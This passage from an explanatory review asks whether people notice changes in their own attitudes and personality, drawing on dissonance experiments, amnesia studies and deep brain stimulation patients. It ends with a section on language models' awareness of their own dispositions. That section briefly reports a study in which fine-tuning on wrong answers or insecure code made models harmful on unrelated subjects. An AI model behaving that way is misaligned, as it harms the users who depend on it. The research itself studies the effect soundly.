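Two experiments in the early 1970s tested self-perception against dissonance by making students' old attitudes hard to ignore. In the critical conditions of both, students chose to write an essay against student control of the curriculum. Snyder and Ebbesen (1972) asked some of them to think about their views for a few minutes before they heard about the essay. Ross and Shulman (1973) reminded some students of the attitude they had stated a week earlier, but only after the essay was finished and just before measuring their attitude again.

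Reminding people of their original attitudes should reduce attitude change if, as self-perception theory holds, they infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when they have little else to go on. It should increase the change if, as dissonance theory holds, people change to escape a conflict between their attitudes and their behaviour, because the reminder sharpens that conflict. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fitted self-perception theory better. Ross and Shulman found more change among the students they had reminded, as they had predicted from dissonance theory.

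The psychologist Greenwald argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that neither result could decide between the two theories, because each can also predict the reverse. If you saw a man at a demonstration carrying a placard in favour of abortion, and then learned that he was a priest who had long opposed it, you might conclude that he felt more strongly than the other demonstrators. A student who judges herself in the same way could infer from her essay that her new attitude is stronger, because she remembers her old one. A supporter of dissonance theory could also say that a clearly remembered commitment resists change.

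Greenwald's objection applies to what the results imply about the two theories, not to the results themselves. Ross and Shulman's students changed their attitudes even though the researchers had just reminded them of their old ones, so people can adopt a new attitude without forgetting the old one.

In the television-violence experiment, by contrast, students reported less change after a reminder. They had only read a text, while Ross and Shulman's students had written something that conflicted with their old view. Dissonance would then be stronger in the essay writers, which may explain the different results, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

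### Can attitudes change without any memory of the cause?

Self-perception and dissonance both seem to require memory. If a person has forgotten a choice, she can hardly infer an attitude from it or feel uncomfortable about it. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* (2001) with 12 patients whose amnesia left them with little or no ability to form new conscious memories, and 12 people of similar age with normal memory.

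Each participant ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. The experimenter then asked whether they would rather hang the pair they had ranked 4th and 10th at home, or the pair they had ranked 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, they ranked all the prints again according to how they felt at that moment.

The gap in rank between the chosen and rejected pairs widened by an average of 2.3 places among the patients and 2.0 among the others. The researchers then asked participants which prints had been in the two pairs and which of those they had chosen. When the patients recognised a print from the pairs, they were right about whether they had chosen it 44% of the time, no better than guessing. The others were right 91% of the time.

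Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change an attitude without remembering the behaviour that caused it. The new attitude would then feel genuine to them, even if it looked like an excuse to others. In a second experiment, 16 students had to count tones while they chose and re-ranked the prints. They recognised about half as many of the prints as 16 students who could ignore the tones, but their rankings shifted by the same amount.

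The memory test was weaker than the percentages suggest, because both groups were close to chance at recognising which four prints had been in the choice. The 44% and 91% are therefore based on roughly 12 and 16 recognised prints. Lieberman and colleagues also acknowledge that the patients' attitudes could have changed as they chose, while they still had the choice in mind.

The more serious problem, which Chen and Risen identified in 2010, is that a choice reveals which option a person liked better all along. Izuma and Murayama (2013) demonstrated this in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* by simulating people whose true preferences never changed. The simulated people's ratings still rose for the options they chose and fell for those they rejected, because the first ratings were noisy.

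Izuma and Murayama note that rankings like those in the amnesia study have the same weakness. Noise in the rankings doesn't depend on memory, so it would affect amnesic patients and healthy people alike. The participants also ranked and re-ranked a second set of prints without choosing between them, and those rankings hardly shifted, but this comparison doesn't solve the problem because the extra information comes from the choice.

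Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with a control for this problem. They studied 12 patients with a milder amnesia caused by degenerative brain disease, and a matched group without it. Participants rated holiday destinations, chose between destinations with similar ratings, and rated them again. For other destinations, they gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have affected either rating.

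In both groups, choosing changed later ratings only when participants remembered which destination they had chosen and which they had rejected. When the patients had forgotten, the gap between their ratings of the two destinations grew no more than it did when they chose after all the ratings. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) had already reported the same link in healthy people.

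Chammat and colleagues conclude that this kind of change requires a memory of the choice. They also scanned 20 healthy people and found that activity in the left hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, followed the same pattern while people gave their second ratings.

The conclusion may still be too strong. The memory test came last, so a participant who had forgotten her choice might guess that she had chosen the destination she now liked more. Such guesses would be right most often when her preferences for the two destinations had moved apart, so some of the apparent memories could be a result of the change in preferences. Chammat and colleagues counted a choice as remembered only if the participant was right about both destinations, but someone guessing from her current preferences could get both right. The scans reduce this worry because they show differences in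 the hippocampus before the memory test began.

The 2001 study is therefore no longer good evidence that attitudes can change without any memory of the cause, though nobody has ruled this out. If Chammat and colleagues are right, people whose preferences shift after a choice remember the choice, but they may not know that it changed their preferences.

### Starting from the present

A simpler explanation is that people trying to remember a past state of mind start from their present one and adjust too little. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) studied this by asking people to predict how they would feel about a future event, and later asking how they felt and what they had predicted.

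A week before the 2008 American presidential election, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how happy they would be with the result if Barack Obama won. Their average prediction was 1.89 on a scale from 1 to 9. A week after Obama's victory, their average happiness was 2.73, and they remembered having predicted 2.44. They therefore perceived an error of only 0.29 points, about 35% of the actual error of 0.84. The order in which they rated their present feelings and recalled their prediction made no difference.

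Since the predictions were close to the bottom of the scale, ordinary forgetting would also tend to raise the remembered predictions. But people's present happiness was a better predictor of what they remembered than their actual prediction was, which forgetting alone does not explain.

To test whether present feelings cause the error, Meyvis and colleagues played music to 52 students while asking how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students who heard a cheerful piece by Mozart remembered expecting a happiness of 6.75 out of 9, on average, and those who heard a sombre one by Mahler remembered 5.54. The difference was only just significant (p = .050), and nobody had recorded the students' real expectations. But the researchers chose which piece each student heard, so if the result holds, the music affected what the students remembered.

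In another experiment, students predicted how much their enjoyment of a jellybean would depend on whether they had just eaten a better or a worse one. The researchers later asked some of them to recall their predictions. These students had predicted a difference of about 30 points, but they experienced a difference of 10 and remembered predicting 12. Few people have any reason to protect themselves from being wrong about jellybeans, so this result is evidence against dissonance as the explanation for the memory error.

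If people simply mix their present state with what they remember, the result is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the weight they give to the present:

recalled rating = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × original rating

The perceived share of change is then 1 − *w*. A share of 0.25, as in the spanking experiment, means that the present had three times the weight of the original. In this account, the share lies between 0 and 1, so people may miss some or all of a change but never exaggerate one. However, the students who took the study-skills course did exaggerate their improvement.

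### Guessing how much people change

Michael Ross, who had studied those students with Conway, proposed an explanation in 1989 that covers both kinds of error. People start from their present attitude, as in anchoring, but then adjust it according to a theory of how much such things change. In its simplest form:

recalled rating = current rating − expected change

The change people perceive in themselves depends on the change they expect, whether or not any took place. For example, someone who believes that political opinions are stable remembers having always thought what she thinks now. After finishing a course, people expect to have improved, so they remember having been worse before it.

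Most people seem to believe that personality changes little. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants rated the five broad personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list, including income, self-esteem and life satisfaction. Only volunteering and going to church were rated as changing similarly little.

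Wright and colleagues then estimated the actual changes using eight long-running panels totaling 166,971 people. Extraversion, which participants had rated as the most stable characteristic, fell by 0.78 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, the sixth-largest change among 32 measures. Self-esteem rose by only 0.22 standard deviations, although participants had rated it as changing about as much as the average item.

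The participants had a reasonable idea of what changes over a lifetime. Their ratings correlated .59 with the size of the actual change across the 24 characteristics that appeared in both parts of the study. But they underestimated changes in personality. This result was less uniform when Wright and colleagues used only the American panels, where participants underestimated the overall change in three or four of the five traits.

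A person who thinks personality is fixed and has become less outgoing could easily conclude that she was never very outgoing. But the participants rated people in general, not themselves, and nobody asked them to recall anything. The list also contained no political attitudes or values. Wright and colleagues point out that people usually expect others to change more than they will themselves, so they may believe even more strongly in their own stability.

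They also suggest that people may see an improvement as uncovering who they really were, and so not count it as a change of personality. The same could be true of changes in values. A man who has become more honest may say he was always honest underneath, even if he remembers his old lies.

Ross's explanation covers more of the findings than the others, partly because it is flexible. A belief that personality is stable does not explain why college students thought they had changed substantially, unless people also believe that college is an exception. Researchers who infer people's beliefs about change from their answers can explain any result, so a proper test has to measure those beliefs before asking people to recall the past.

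The simple formula also leaves out memory, which clearly played some part in the 2016 election study. People probably work out their past attitude from a weak memory of it, their present attitude and their theory of how attitudes change, and they rely more on the theory when the memory is poor.

### Inventing reasons

In their 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked why they did something, people give a reason that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

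People overlook what changed them when they have a good reason for their present opinion, because they see no need to look for another cause. The high-school students who came to oppose busing, for example, did not credit the classmate who had argued with them. People can produce such reasons readily. When the photographs they had chosen were swapped for others, they gave reasons for choosing the new ones.

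Nisbett and Wilson's argument is about what causes people's opinions. It doesn't explain why people misremember the opinions themselves, because a person can be wrong about why she holds an opinion and still remember when she adopted it.

### Considering the thing itself

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Richard Moran pointed out that people normally answer questions about their own minds by thinking about what the question is about, not by inspecting their thoughts. If someone asks whether you think there will be a war, you consider armies and governments, just as you would if asked whether there will be one. Similarly, a woman who wonders whether she values loyalty will think about her friends and what it would mean to betray them.

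Thinking about loyalty is usually a good way for a person to find out how much she values it now, but not how much she valued it last year. If she uses the same method to answer a question about the past, she will get today's answer. She couldn't detect even a complete reversal this way, because her new values would shape what she thought about loyalty. She could be sincere and right about her present values and still have no evidence that she used to hold them.

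This explanation rests on an argument about how people answer questions rather than on an experiment, and it doesn't predict how large the errors will be. It is also incomplete, because people have other ways to answer questions about the past. Most Democrats in the 2016 study remembered whether they had backed Clinton for the nomination, and they could not have worked that out by considering her merits in the autumn.

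### With a full written record

Suppose a woman has written down her opinions every year for ten years, along with the exact wording of each question. She reads her old answers and sees that one differs from what she thinks today. How she reacts may depend on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What should happen when she reads the old answer |
|---|---|
| Self-perception | She treats it as evidence of what she thinks. If her present view is weak, it moves towards the old one. |
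| Dissonance | The conflict makes her uncomfortable. She explains the old answer away or defends her new view more strongly. |
| A theory of change | She sees the difference, but her beliefs about how much people change affect whether she calls it a real change or a careless answer. |
| Anchoring on the present | She no longer has to estimate her old view, so the mistake disappears. |
| Invented reasons | She accepts that she has changed but gives a plausible reason that may be wrong. |
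| Considering the thing itself | She learns what she used to think, but her present view still seems the correct one. |

The jellybean experiment provides some evidence for anchoring. After students had tasted the jellybeans, the researchers put some students' original predictions on top of their next set of papers, supposedly to keep each person's materials together. All the students then made a similar prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen their old predictions now expected the order of flavours to matter 31.8 points less on average, compared with 11.9 points less for the others.

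This gap arose partly because the reminded students had started with more extreme predictions. Judging by the published averages, they went from about 41 points to 9, while the others went from about 30 to 18. The reminded students still ended up closer to what they had experienced. They apparently accepted the record and learned from it, without moving back towards their old prediction.

People can easily accept that they made a wrong prediction about sweets, because they found out by tasting them. No similar test shows that an old opinion about loyalty or taxes was wrong, and reminding people of their old attitudes has had mixed effects.

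A better test would ask people to write down their present view, show them the record, and then ask whether they had changed. If anchoring is the main cause of the mistake, nearly everyone should accept the difference, whatever the topic. If dissonance is the main cause, people should make excuses mainly where a change would embarrass them. If Ross is right, excuses should come mostly from people who said beforehand that such opinions rarely change.

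## Do patients notice when treatment or disease changes their personality?

Apart from the patients with amnesia, the people in the studies so far had healthy brains. A brain disease or its treatment may change both a patient's personality and her ability to judge it. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease is a useful case because the patient and her family know exactly when it began, and doctors can turn the current up or down and observe the effect.

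The electrodes usually go into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that is part of a circuit controlling movement. Wilt and colleagues explain that neighbouring circuits are involved in emotion, motivation and self-restraint. Current that spreads into them could make a patient happier, rasher or more irritable while it steadies her hands.

### What patients and caregivers report

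Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2014), in *Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation*, interviewed 27 patients with Parkinson's disease before surgery and a year after it. They also asked 23 caregivers whether the patient's personality had changed. Six patients said it had, compared with ten caregivers.

These totals give only a range for how many of the 23 pairs disagreed. If every patient who noticed a change had a caregiver who noticed it too, there were four pairs in which only the caregiver saw a change. If no patient and caregiver both saw a change, 16 pairs disagreed. Assuming the caregivers were always right, the patients missed between 40% and 100% of the changes.

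The difference between six patients and ten caregivers may be due to chance. Lewis and colleagues also found that standard questionnaires did not adequately reflect the changes that patients described in the interviews. Either some patients perceived changes that had not happened, or the questionnaires did not measure the right things. Patients who tended towards unusually high spirits and energy before surgery were more likely to perceive a change. They may have changed more than the others or been quicker to notice.

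Pham and colleagues found that relatives saw less forethought in patients three months after surgery, while the patients did not, but the evidence for this gap is weaker than it first appears. The researchers added the impulsiveness questionnaire partway through the study, so only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times. With 20 patients, the study had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation. The patients' ratings also did not differ significantly from the relatives' on any of the questionnaire's four scales. A change can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups differ very little.

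Patients and caregivers agreed more in a larger study. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, recruited 52 patients, each with a care partner, and asked the patients which three of their characteristics they most feared losing. Before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it, patients and partners each rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the patient showed these characteristics. Average ratings rose in both groups, and patients whose ratings rose more tended to have partners whose ratings also rose more.

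Unlike the healthy students and their friends, the pairs in that study agreed about the direction of change, and nobody had to remember what the patient used to be like. Perhaps surgery changed the patients more than 18 months at college changed the students. Couples may also have talked about how the patient was doing and come to share a view. The method would miss changes in traits that nobody thought to list. For example, a man who fears losing his sense of humour may not think to mention his caution with money.

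Other studies show that patients and caregivers can give similar accounts overall. In *Triple perspective*, patients, caregivers and neurologists rated the patients' psychological improvement six months after surgery. The average rating was 6.4 from 25 patients, 6.1 from 21 caregivers, and 5.9 from neurologists, who rated 20 of the patients. But similar averages can hide disagreement within pairs, and feeling better is different from having a changed personality.

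Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before deep brain stimulation surgery and nine months after it. Participants described changes for the better and for the worse, which some attributed to the stimulation and others did not. According to *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of interview studies, these patients and caregivers seemed largely unaware that personality change was a risk of the treatment. If so, they had less reason to look for it.

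### Patients who feel more like themselves

Some patients can describe in detail how they have changed. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as a person, and one felt less herself.

The question "did you change as a person?" turned out to be ambiguous. One participant might say she had changed completely because she was at last the person she really was, while another might say she had not changed at all because she had been this person all along, underneath the compulsions. They would agree about what had happened to them, but a yes-or-no questionnaire would count one as noticing a change and the other as missing it.

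One of the four who said they were unchanged, a man the researchers call Peter, had spent decades absorbed in rituals and now had time for his family. He said that his convictions were the same and only his life was different. Yet his own spontaneous answers sometimes surprised him, and when he heard himself accept an invitation, he would wonder whether that was really him. He seems to have noticed that his behaviour had changed but not to have counted this as a change in himself.

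These interviews cannot show what share of patients notice a change. De Haan and colleagues chose participants for the variety of their experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended articulate patients. The interviews took place six months to seven and a half years after surgery, and the researchers had no earlier interviews to compare them with.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that patients generally behaved differently but had kept their fundamental views and values. Some said they had always held their opinions and only now dared to voice them. The evidence for this conclusion is the patients' own accounts, but people whose opinions have changed often say that they always held the new ones.

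One participant's account also fits the conclusion poorly. A woman the researchers call Janet said that she used to put keeping a friendship above her own annoyance but no longer did. She had lost friends and become less interested in other people, and she did not much like this. She still thought that her present self was the real one and that her illness had made her too accommodating. She may be right, but giving less weight to friendship is still a change in something close to a value.

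### Turning the current up and down

Doctors can adjust the stimulation within minutes, so they can sometimes watch a patient change. De Haan and colleagues describe a man they call Adrian, who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for about fifty years. A few minutes after his doctors switched on the current, someone asked whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He had not, but he agreed as soon as he thought about it. He later referred to his self before the operation as "Adrian-1" and his self after it as "Adrian-2."

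Adrian could remember how he had felt a few minutes earlier and could judge how he felt now, but he did not compare the two until somebody asked. His failure was much milder than that of a patient who cannot assess himself. But if nobody had asked, he might not have noticed the change for some time, even though it was sudden and large and people in the room were waiting for it.

Another participant noticed a change without prompting. Stimulation greatly increased her sexual desire, which felt as though it belonged to somebody standing next to her. After her therapist adjusted the settings, she said that she was herself again. She was slower to understand a different change. She had become short-tempered, and put this down to her own personality until a therapist who had known her since she was 15 remarked that it had not been like her. She then felt that the remark confirmed something she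 had already sensed.

Similar cases occur in Parkinson's disease. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients, eight of whom said they had at times felt estranged from themselves after surgery. One of them, Patient 07, set out to walk to her husband, who was several days away, on a day when doctors had turned up her stimulation. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", she said. She knew that the current was causing this and that the doctors could correct it, but she felt unable to stop herself.

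Patient 09 seems to have had less insight at the time. After her operation, she felt 15 years younger and so strong that she tried to move a pool table, which ruptured a disc in her back. She later could not understand why she had thought she could do it.

Both women spoke to the researchers years after their operations. A patient can recognise afterwards that she was not herself without having recognised it at the time, and Patient 07's memory of having known all along could be a reconstruction. Researchers need to ask patients during such an episode to find out what they notice at the time.

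De Haan and colleagues compare this problem to drunkenness, since drunk people seldom think their condition is a problem. Stimulation that makes a patient carefree could also make her unconcerned about having changed. In an earlier study by the same group, several patients said they had become more careless but worried little about how they had changed, although their partners sometimes did worry.

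Alzforum, a site that covers research on Alzheimer's and related diseases, describes a case that researchers in Amsterdam published in 2007. A man with Parkinson's disease became addicted to slot machines after deep brain stimulation (DBS). He had no history of compulsive gambling, and his family described him as "stingy". His doctors eventually controlled the gambling by changing his medication, so the stimulation may not have been the only cause.

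### Dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. Doctors usually treat it first with drugs that replace dopamine or with drugs that imitate it, called dopamine agonists. Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, behaviours that doctors call impulse-control disorders. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 17% of patients who take dopamine agonists develop one.

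There is good evidence that the drugs contribute. The behaviour tends to begin soon after a patient starts the drug or takes a higher dose, and it often ends when the patient stops taking it. But most patients never develop such a disorder, and those with a personal or family history of addiction or impulsive behaviour are more likely to. Someone who had always enjoyed betting could easily see his heavier gambling as a continuation of that habit.

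Patient 07, who had experienced both treatments, said she knew when doctors had turned up her stimulation, whereas the drugs "creep up on you", so that "you don't know what's happening". This is one woman's remark, but it fits the Berlin speed-dating study, in which people were best at judging the change they could infer from an obvious event, such as having children. A patient whose doctor has just turned up the stimulation has such an event to reason from, unlike one who has slowly become keener on shopping over a year of tablets.

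Comparing patients' and carers' accounts is a less reliable way to judge patients' awareness of gambling than their awareness of a trait such as cheerfulness. A man who tells his doctor that he does not gamble may know that he does and be ashamed of it. A wife may also not know that her husband gambles until she sees a bank statement, and until then his account, if honest, is better than hers. When the two accounts differ, a researcher needs to know what each person had the chance to observe and what each had a reason to hide.

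The drugs also complicate research on DBS, because surgery allows doctors to reduce them. In Pham and colleagues' study, the average daily dose of dopamine medication fell by nearly half within three months, and the share of patients on dopamine agonists fell from 92.5% to 45%. According to *Caregiver Burden in Partners of Parkinsonian Patients with Deep Brain Stimulation*, withdrawing these drugs can cause apathy, anxiety and depression, while stimulation that spreads too far can cause mania or impulse-control disorders. A wife who says that her husband has lost interest in everything since the operation may be right, but the cause may be the reduction in his medication rather than the stimulation.

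### How often does stimulation change personality?

Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) causes lasting personality changes that patients could notice or miss. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 review in which Gilbert and two co-authors found that only 21 of 64 papers identified personality changes after DBS. The reviewers judged that eight of those 21 provided significant evidence. Philosophers and ethicists had meanwhile published many papers that treated such changes as common and harmful.

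Wilt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about personality traits in 2021, finding "very little evidence" that they change after DBS. Most studies found no change in a given trait or gave mixed results. But most of these studies were small, so they could detect only large effects, and only one was a randomised trial. An average can also stay the same when some patients become more impulsive and others less so.

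Kubu and colleagues add that much of what people call personality change is a temporary side effect. They cite Patient 07, whose condition they do not consider an enduring change in how she felt, thought and behaved, because her doctors could correct it by adjusting the current. This distinction is sensible for a doctor advising patients about surgery. It matters less for self-knowledge, because patients may or may not notice that they are behaving out of character even when the change lasts only a month.

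Doctors also cannot always remove the side effect by adjusting the treatment. Adrian's wife was glad that he had lost most of his compulsions, but she said he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came straight back.

If lasting change is rare, most patients who say they are the same will be right, even if their saying so is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that one patient in ten changes, that those who change deny it 80% of the time, and that 10% of the others wrongly report a change. When a patient says he hasn't changed, his doctor should lower her estimate of the chance that he has from 10% to 9%. She would be right to believe him, but almost entirely because few patients change.

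Wilt and colleagues treat values and goals as a separate layer of personality from traits, and found few studies of them. Kubu and colleagues describe a study in which patients ranked what they hoped to do after surgery, such as continuing to work or attending a grandson's football games. Most patients had reordered their goals within three months. The changes in how they ranked these activities were subtle and unrelated to how much their ability to do them had improved. Kubu and colleagues conclude that deep brain stimulation (DBS) did not change what patients valued most.

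The result suggests that patients did not reorder their goals simply because some had become easier to achieve. The stimulation may have affected the order in some other way, but the result cannot establish this, because people who rank the same list twice often give different orders. A list of activities is also only a rough guide to someone's values, since a man may go to football games because he loves his grandson, feels a duty to go or is interested in football.

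Several of these papers come from one group. Kubu also co-wrote Wilt and colleagues' review and Merner and colleagues' study, and she works at a hospital that offers DBS. Her group reasonably argues that experience with patients helps researchers distinguish between side effects, disease and lasting change. But agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

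### Disease, recovery and expectation

When a patient's personality changes after deep brain stimulation (DBS), the treatment may not be the cause. Parkinson's disease itself often brings depression, anxiety or apathy, and it continues to progress after surgery. In a pilot study that Kubu and colleagues describe, many of the 34 patients thought the disease had changed their personality, while fewer thought DBS had. The changes they attributed to the disease were more often for the worse, and those they attributed to DBS were more often for the better.

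Recovery can also change how people behave. A man who can walk steadily again may go out more and argue about where to go, without any change in his character. De Haan and colleagues' patients had psychotherapy alongside the stimulation, and some returned to work or to a social life after decades of illness. Any treatment that relieved severe anxiety might have had many of the same effects.

In preliminary results from Kubu and colleagues, people awaiting DBS expected their most prized traits to return towards the level they remembered from before the illness, while patients not having the operation expected further decline. The students who took the study-skills course had also expected to improve, and they later remembered having been worse than they were. A patient who hopes surgery will restore his old self could likewise adjust his memory of that self until it resembles the man he has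 become.

Researchers can measure the effect of expectation by implanting electrodes in every patient and leaving the current off in some. De Haan and colleagues cite such a trial for severe depression, in which 3 of 15 patients with the current on had improved after 16 weeks, compared with 2 of 14 with it off. Another trial of DBS for depression did find a difference. These trials measured depression, but the same design could show how often patients and their families report a new personality with the current off.

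### Why a caregiver may be wrong

Researchers tend to treat the caregiver's account as more accurate than the patient's, and often it may be, because caregivers see how the patient behaves and have no electrode affecting their judgement. But caregivers also have their own interest in how the patient behaves. Alzforum describes a French study that included 12 couples who had no notable marital problems before one partner had deep brain stimulation (DBS). Five of the couples came into conflict afterwards. One woman said that she and her husband had been a perfect couple while he was ill, but now he wanted to go out and meet people, and she would rather have him "nice and docile" again.

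She may have described his new behaviour accurately. If a researcher had asked whether his personality had changed, she would probably have said yes, while he might have said that he was finally well. Their answers would count as a disagreement in a study like Lewis and colleagues', but they would not show that he lacked insight.

A caregiver also has to remember what the patient was like before, and her memory is prone to the same errors as his. If she now finds him selfish, she may remember him as selfish from the start and report no change. If she believes that brain surgery changes people, she may remember him as calmer before the operation than he was. Some relatives never knew the patient without the illness, so they have no healthy version of him for comparison. De Haan and colleagues point out that this is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which often begins in childhood or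 adolescence.

Ratings made at the time don't depend on memory, and they suggest less dramatic changes. Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, followed 64 patients and their caregivers from before surgery and questioned them repeatedly afterwards. On the whole, DBS did not change how caregivers appraised the patients' psychiatric symptoms. This is consistent with the cases of Adrian and Patient 07, since large changes in a few patients may barely affect an average.

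### Dementia and outdated self-knowledge

Most DBS patients can still recognise a change when someone points it out, but people with dementia can lose that ability. Tippett, Prebble and Addis (2018), in *The Persistence of the Self over Time in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, studied 15 people with probable Alzheimer's disease, 15 with milder memory impairment, and a healthy comparison group. Participants wrote twenty statements beginning "I am" about their current selves and twenty about themselves in their early twenties. An interviewer then asked how they had changed, whether they were still the same person, and why.

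People with Alzheimer's disease believed about as firmly as healthy people that they were the same person, but they explained this belief less well. When asked whether they were the same person, one participant with severe impairment answered "Yes, oh yes!" but, when asked why, could say only that it felt that way. Among participants with Alzheimer's, those who believed most strongly that their core self had persisted tended to give the weakest explanations.

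People can feel that they are the same person even though their personality has changed. A healthy woman of 75 may say that she is the person she was at 25 but has become far more patient. The study therefore does not show that the patients were wrong. It does suggest that people need very little evidence to keep feeling that they are the same person. If people with and without Alzheimer's disease say they are the same about equally often, a listener cannot tell from that answer whether the disease has affected the speaker.

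Patients can also report a change that has not happened. Tippett and colleagues mention a patient known as C.W., who has no memories of particular events in his life and constantly reports that he is conscious for the first time, though he has been conscious many times before.

Tippett and colleagues distinguish memories of particular events from general knowledge about one's own life, which can survive longer. This suggests how a patient could come to hold an outdated view of himself. A man may have known for forty years that he is patient with children. If he has forgotten that he shouted at his grandchildren last week, nothing in his memory contradicts that view, and he would confidently describe his old personality as his present one.

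Frontotemporal dementia is a harder case for this explanation. It damages the front and sides of the brain and often changes a person's character before it noticeably affects memory. Some patients who have become cold or tactless still describe themselves as warm and considerate, as they used to be. They may remember what they did last week but not recognise it as tactless, so it doesn't change how they see themselves.

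A researcher can test whether such a patient is describing his former self by asking a relative to describe him both as he is now and as he was before the illness. If the patient's description of himself matches the relative's description of him before the illness, his self-knowledge may be out of date. But most people like to describe themselves as warm and considerate, so a man who was flattering himself would give much the same answer. Traits that were unattractive before the illness can help distinguish the two explanations. A man who used to be stubborn and has become passive would still call himself stubborn if his self-knowledge were out of date, but he would have no reason to if he were flattering himself.

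Patients with anosognosia, who are unaware of their own deficits, usually underestimate how impaired they are. Pham and colleagues note that in earlier studies people with degenerative brain diseases tended to rate themselves as less impaired than their caregivers rated them. Some of those studies linked poor awareness to circuits that connect the frontal lobes with deeper structures. Parkinson's disease and deep brain stimulation both affect these circuits, so Pham and colleagues expected their patients to miss changes in themselves, but their results are too weak to confirm this.

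### Four reasons for saying "I am the same"

A patient whose wife says he has changed may disagree with her for quite different reasons, and only one of them is anosognosia.

| Reason | What the patient believes | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | He knows or suspects that he has changed but avoids admitting it. | He admits more when it costs him nothing. |
| Adaptation | He noticed the change at first and has since got used to it. | In interviews soon after the change, he remarked on it. |
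| Approval | He knows that he behaves differently but regards this as his real self. | He and his wife describe the same behaviour and judge it differently. |
| Anosognosia | He believes that he behaves as he always did. | He does not recognise the change even with clear examples and no reason to hide it. |

A single interview can rarely distinguish a patient who has adapted to a personality change from one who never noticed it. Peter was still surprised by his own answers, but if he stops being surprised, he may tell an interviewer in ten years that he was always like this, just as someone who never noticed the change might. Repeated interviews would show the difference if the first took place early enough.

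Denial and anosognosia are also easy to confuse, since in both cases the patient rejects what his family says. Losing one's character is frightening, so a patient in early dementia has good reason to avoid discussing it. An innocent explanation may make it easier for him to admit a change, much as participants in the moral survey could say they had misread the question. If he agrees that he has been short-tempered lately because he sleeps badly, he has noticed the change in his temper.

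The reasons can also occur together in one person. Adrian readily agreed that he had changed completely, and he approved of the change. He thought he had become the man he would have been without his illness, and took his likeness to his father as a sign of this. But according to his wife, he did not notice when people found him annoying. If she was right, he approved of one change and was unaware of another. Better information might have corrected his unawareness, but it would not have settled whether he had become more himself. He and his wife agreed that he was very different, but disagreed about which man was the real one.

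## Do language models notice when they have been altered?

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions as an assistant. Researchers can alter a model, ask it about the alteration, and put the same questions to an unaltered copy to count false alarms. Doctors cannot make this comparison with a patient who receives brain stimulation, because they cannot keep a copy of her as she was before.

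A model's lasting tendencies depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. Researchers can also alter the model's activity, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is more like a change of values, whereas altering activity is more like turning up the current in an electrode.

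A model can correctly describe its new disposition without recognising that it used to be different. The students who turned against busing could likewise state their new opinion, but they didn't realise it was new.

### Describing a new disposition

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, without stating what the behaviour was. Lindsey (2026) recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the models could then describe the behaviour. When asked how it tended to choose between two lotteries, a model trained to take risks answered that it was risk-seeking.

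Lindsey also describes a later experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, whose results are harder to explain as lucky guesses. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to choose between options using a randomly chosen weight for each feature. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

Both experiments concern the model's current disposition. So does *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions after researchers changed the behaviour. A model can make the new predictions without any information about how it behaved before.

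In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code, which partly reversed the change. At each stage they measured how harmfully the models behaved and had them rate themselves on qualities such as good or evil.

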